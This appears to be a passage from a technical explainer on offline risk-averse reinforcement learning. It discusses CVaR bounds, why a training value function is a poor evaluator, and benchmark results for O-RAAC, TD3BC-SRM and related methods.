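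|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | −0.1 | 568 | −568 |
| Always bold | −10 | 264 | −274 |

The rule selects the bold policy and would keep selecting it until the log had about 1.4 million records. Neither score is a meaningful lower bound, because no CVaR in the example can be below −10. Raising both scores to −10 would tie them, which at least wouldn't favour the bold policy. The wrong choice doesn't violate the guarantee, which allows a shortfall of over 1,100.

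Wan and colleagues conclude that learning with general risk measures is statistically no harder than learning for the mean. The error does shrink at the same rate with more records and depend on overlap in the same way, but the bound is still proportional to L. In the example, L is 12 for the mean and 240 for CVaR, so CVaR needs roughly 400 times as many records for the same bound on the shortfall.

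They also argue that no method can achieve a faster rate for a class of measures that includes CVaR. Their difficult cases use rewards of 0 and 1, and even the best policy gets 0 at least a quarter of the time. At α = 0.05, every policy therefore has a lower-tail CVaR of 0, so these cases don't establish a limit on how fast a method can learn to avoid rare failures. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it leaves longer episodes to future work.

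### Why the training value function is a poor judge

Pessimistic training produces a value function that already predicts the target policy's returns. Developers could conveniently reuse it to evaluate the policy, but its errors are likely to be largest where an independent check matters most.

Jiang and Xie give an exact formula for the error in a mean return estimated from a value function f:

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E_{d^\pi}\big[f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big]$$

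Here s′ is the next state, and f(s′,π) is its value averaged over the target's actions. The expression in brackets is the Bellman error, the difference between an action's value and the value implied by its reward and the next state. The formula averages this error over the target's visits, but training can reduce it only over the explorer's visits.

In the four-decision example, the target reaches the state with the worn component after three cautious actions. Suppose the value function overestimates the value of a fourth cautious action there by 1 and has no Bellman error elsewhere. The target takes that action in 81% of its episodes, so without discounting the estimated mean return is 0.81 too high. The explorer takes it in only 0.16% of episodes, so the error averages 0.0016 per episode in the log, and a training procedure could easily miss it.

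The same problem affects the tail. If the log contains no failures after cautious actions, training will favour the always-cautious policy partly for that reason, and an evaluation that uses the same value function will then favour it too.

Wrong assumptions about the return distribution can have the same effect even when the agent collects its own data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues simulated a car that risked a random penalty whenever it exceeded a speed limit. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed returns overestimated the CVaR of driving fast and learned to do so, with a true CVaR of 15.8 at α = 0.1. Their own algorithm, which learned the whole return distribution, kept the car below the limit and achieved a CVaR of 48.0. Using the first algorithm's value function to evaluate its policy would have repeated the overestimate.

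Developers can fit a second value function to episodes held out of training. This prevents the policy from exploiting the second function's chance errors, but the training and held-out episodes come from the same explorer and rarely contain the states that the explorer avoids. Weighted corrections from the held-out episodes help only where those episodes include relevant records.

Wan and colleagues' method is a partial exception. Its confidence limits cover every candidate at once, so the chosen policy's lower bound remains valid even when the policy was selected using the same data. A high enough bound can serve as a certificate, but the bound can also be far too low to be useful, as the example's score of −274 shows. A penalty that developers tune for good performance has no such guarantee.

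### Risk-averse policies learned from logs

Armengol Urpí and colleagues' offline algorithm, O-RAAC, learns the distribution of returns and a model of the explorer's actions. For each state, it draws an action from this model and adds a limited adjustment trained to raise CVaR. The best limit depended on the task. When the limit was close to zero, the policy copied the explorer and had a poor CVaR, but when it was too loose, the value function's errors in unfamiliar situations made the policy worse.

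The researchers tested O-RAAC on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots, using data from both partly trained and expert agents. They then added random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far. Most of the recorded behaviour was in the penalised region, so these agents were bold under the new penalties, although nobody had trained them to seek risk.

The table shows CVaR at α = 0.1. The middle column gives the better of two offline methods that maximise the mean.

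| Robot and data | Explorer | Best risk-neutral method | O-RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained | 9 | 66 | 214 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 100 | 556 | 595 |
| Walker2D, partly trained | −56 | 517 | 751 |
| Walker2D, expert | 1,028 | 1,017 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, partly trained | 674 | 1,252 | 1,416 |
| Hopper, expert | 827 | 852 | 980 |

O-RAAC had the highest CVaR in all six settings, though its lead on the expert HalfCheetah data was small compared with the variation between runs. Without the model of the explorer, the algorithm did much worse in every setting. A risk-averse policy can therefore be learned from a risk-seeking explorer's data, and keeping the policy close to the logged actions can help.

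However, the penalties were not rare. A HalfCheetah that ran too fast throughout an episode would receive about 20 penalties in 200 steps, so the log contained ample evidence that speed was dangerous. These experiments don't test what happens when the log lacks examples of the target's failures.

The evaluation also relied on the simulator. Armengol Urpí and colleagues ran 20 fresh episodes at regular intervals during training, kept the policy with the best CVaR, and tested it on 100 more episodes for each of five random seeds. At α = 0.1, that choice depended on the two worst episodes in each set of 20. Developers with only a log couldn't have chosen the policy or measured its final performance this way.

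Moghimi and Ku compared risk-averse training with several alternatives on a wider range of tasks. Their risk measure usually combined CVaR with the mean, and unlike O-RAAC, their method optimises the risk of the complete return. One version, TD3BC-SRM, adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The table compares it with TD3BC, the risk-neutral algorithm it is based on. Scores are CVaR, scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert, with the standard deviation across seeds.

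| Task | α | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 0.1 | 37.3 ± 2.4 | 43.7 ± 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 43.2 ± 2.6 | 38.6 ± 13.1 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 56.6 ± 14.6 | 43.4 ± 3.9 |
| Walker2D | 0.2 | 69.8 ± 20.5 | 81.9 ± 4.5 |

The HIV data came from an agent's training run up to the point where it reached 40% of expert performance, and the robot data came from a partly trained agent. Risk-averse training helped in two tasks and gave a lower average CVaR in the other two. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the weaker results may be due to noisy estimates of the low quantiles, which are based on few samples. O-RAAC scored below the risk-neutral algorithm in all four tasks, which weakens its earlier lead as evidence for risk-averse training in general.

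The HIV results also suggest that combining pessimism with risk aversion can make an algorithm too cautious. CODAC, which combines deliberately low value estimates with a risk measure applied afresh at each state, scored only 10.9. Moghimi and Ku suggest that this combination may have kept it from reaching better states. Rigter and colleagues instead learn a model of the environment and optimise a nested risk measure. Moghimi and Ku didn't include that approach in these comparisons, and they warn that model errors can build up over long episodes.

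Moghimi and Ku's portfolio experiment came closest to an evaluation from records. The task was to divide money between US shares, gold and cash, using daily prices from 2005 to 2024. They trained risk-averse policies on the experience of an agent that had learned from the first 80% of the period, then tested them on the remaining 20%. Training on CVaR alone raised the CVaR score at α = 0.2 from 0.8 to 33.2, but the standard deviation across seeds was 40.6. The test period contains only about sixteen separate episodes of 63 trading days, so the worst fifth is about three episodes.

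The agent's trades don't affect prices in this experiment, so anyone can replay a new policy on the recorded prices and calculate its returns without weights or a model of what would have happened. Replay doesn't work for a medical treatment policy, because a patient's recorded response to one dose doesn't show how they would have responded to another.
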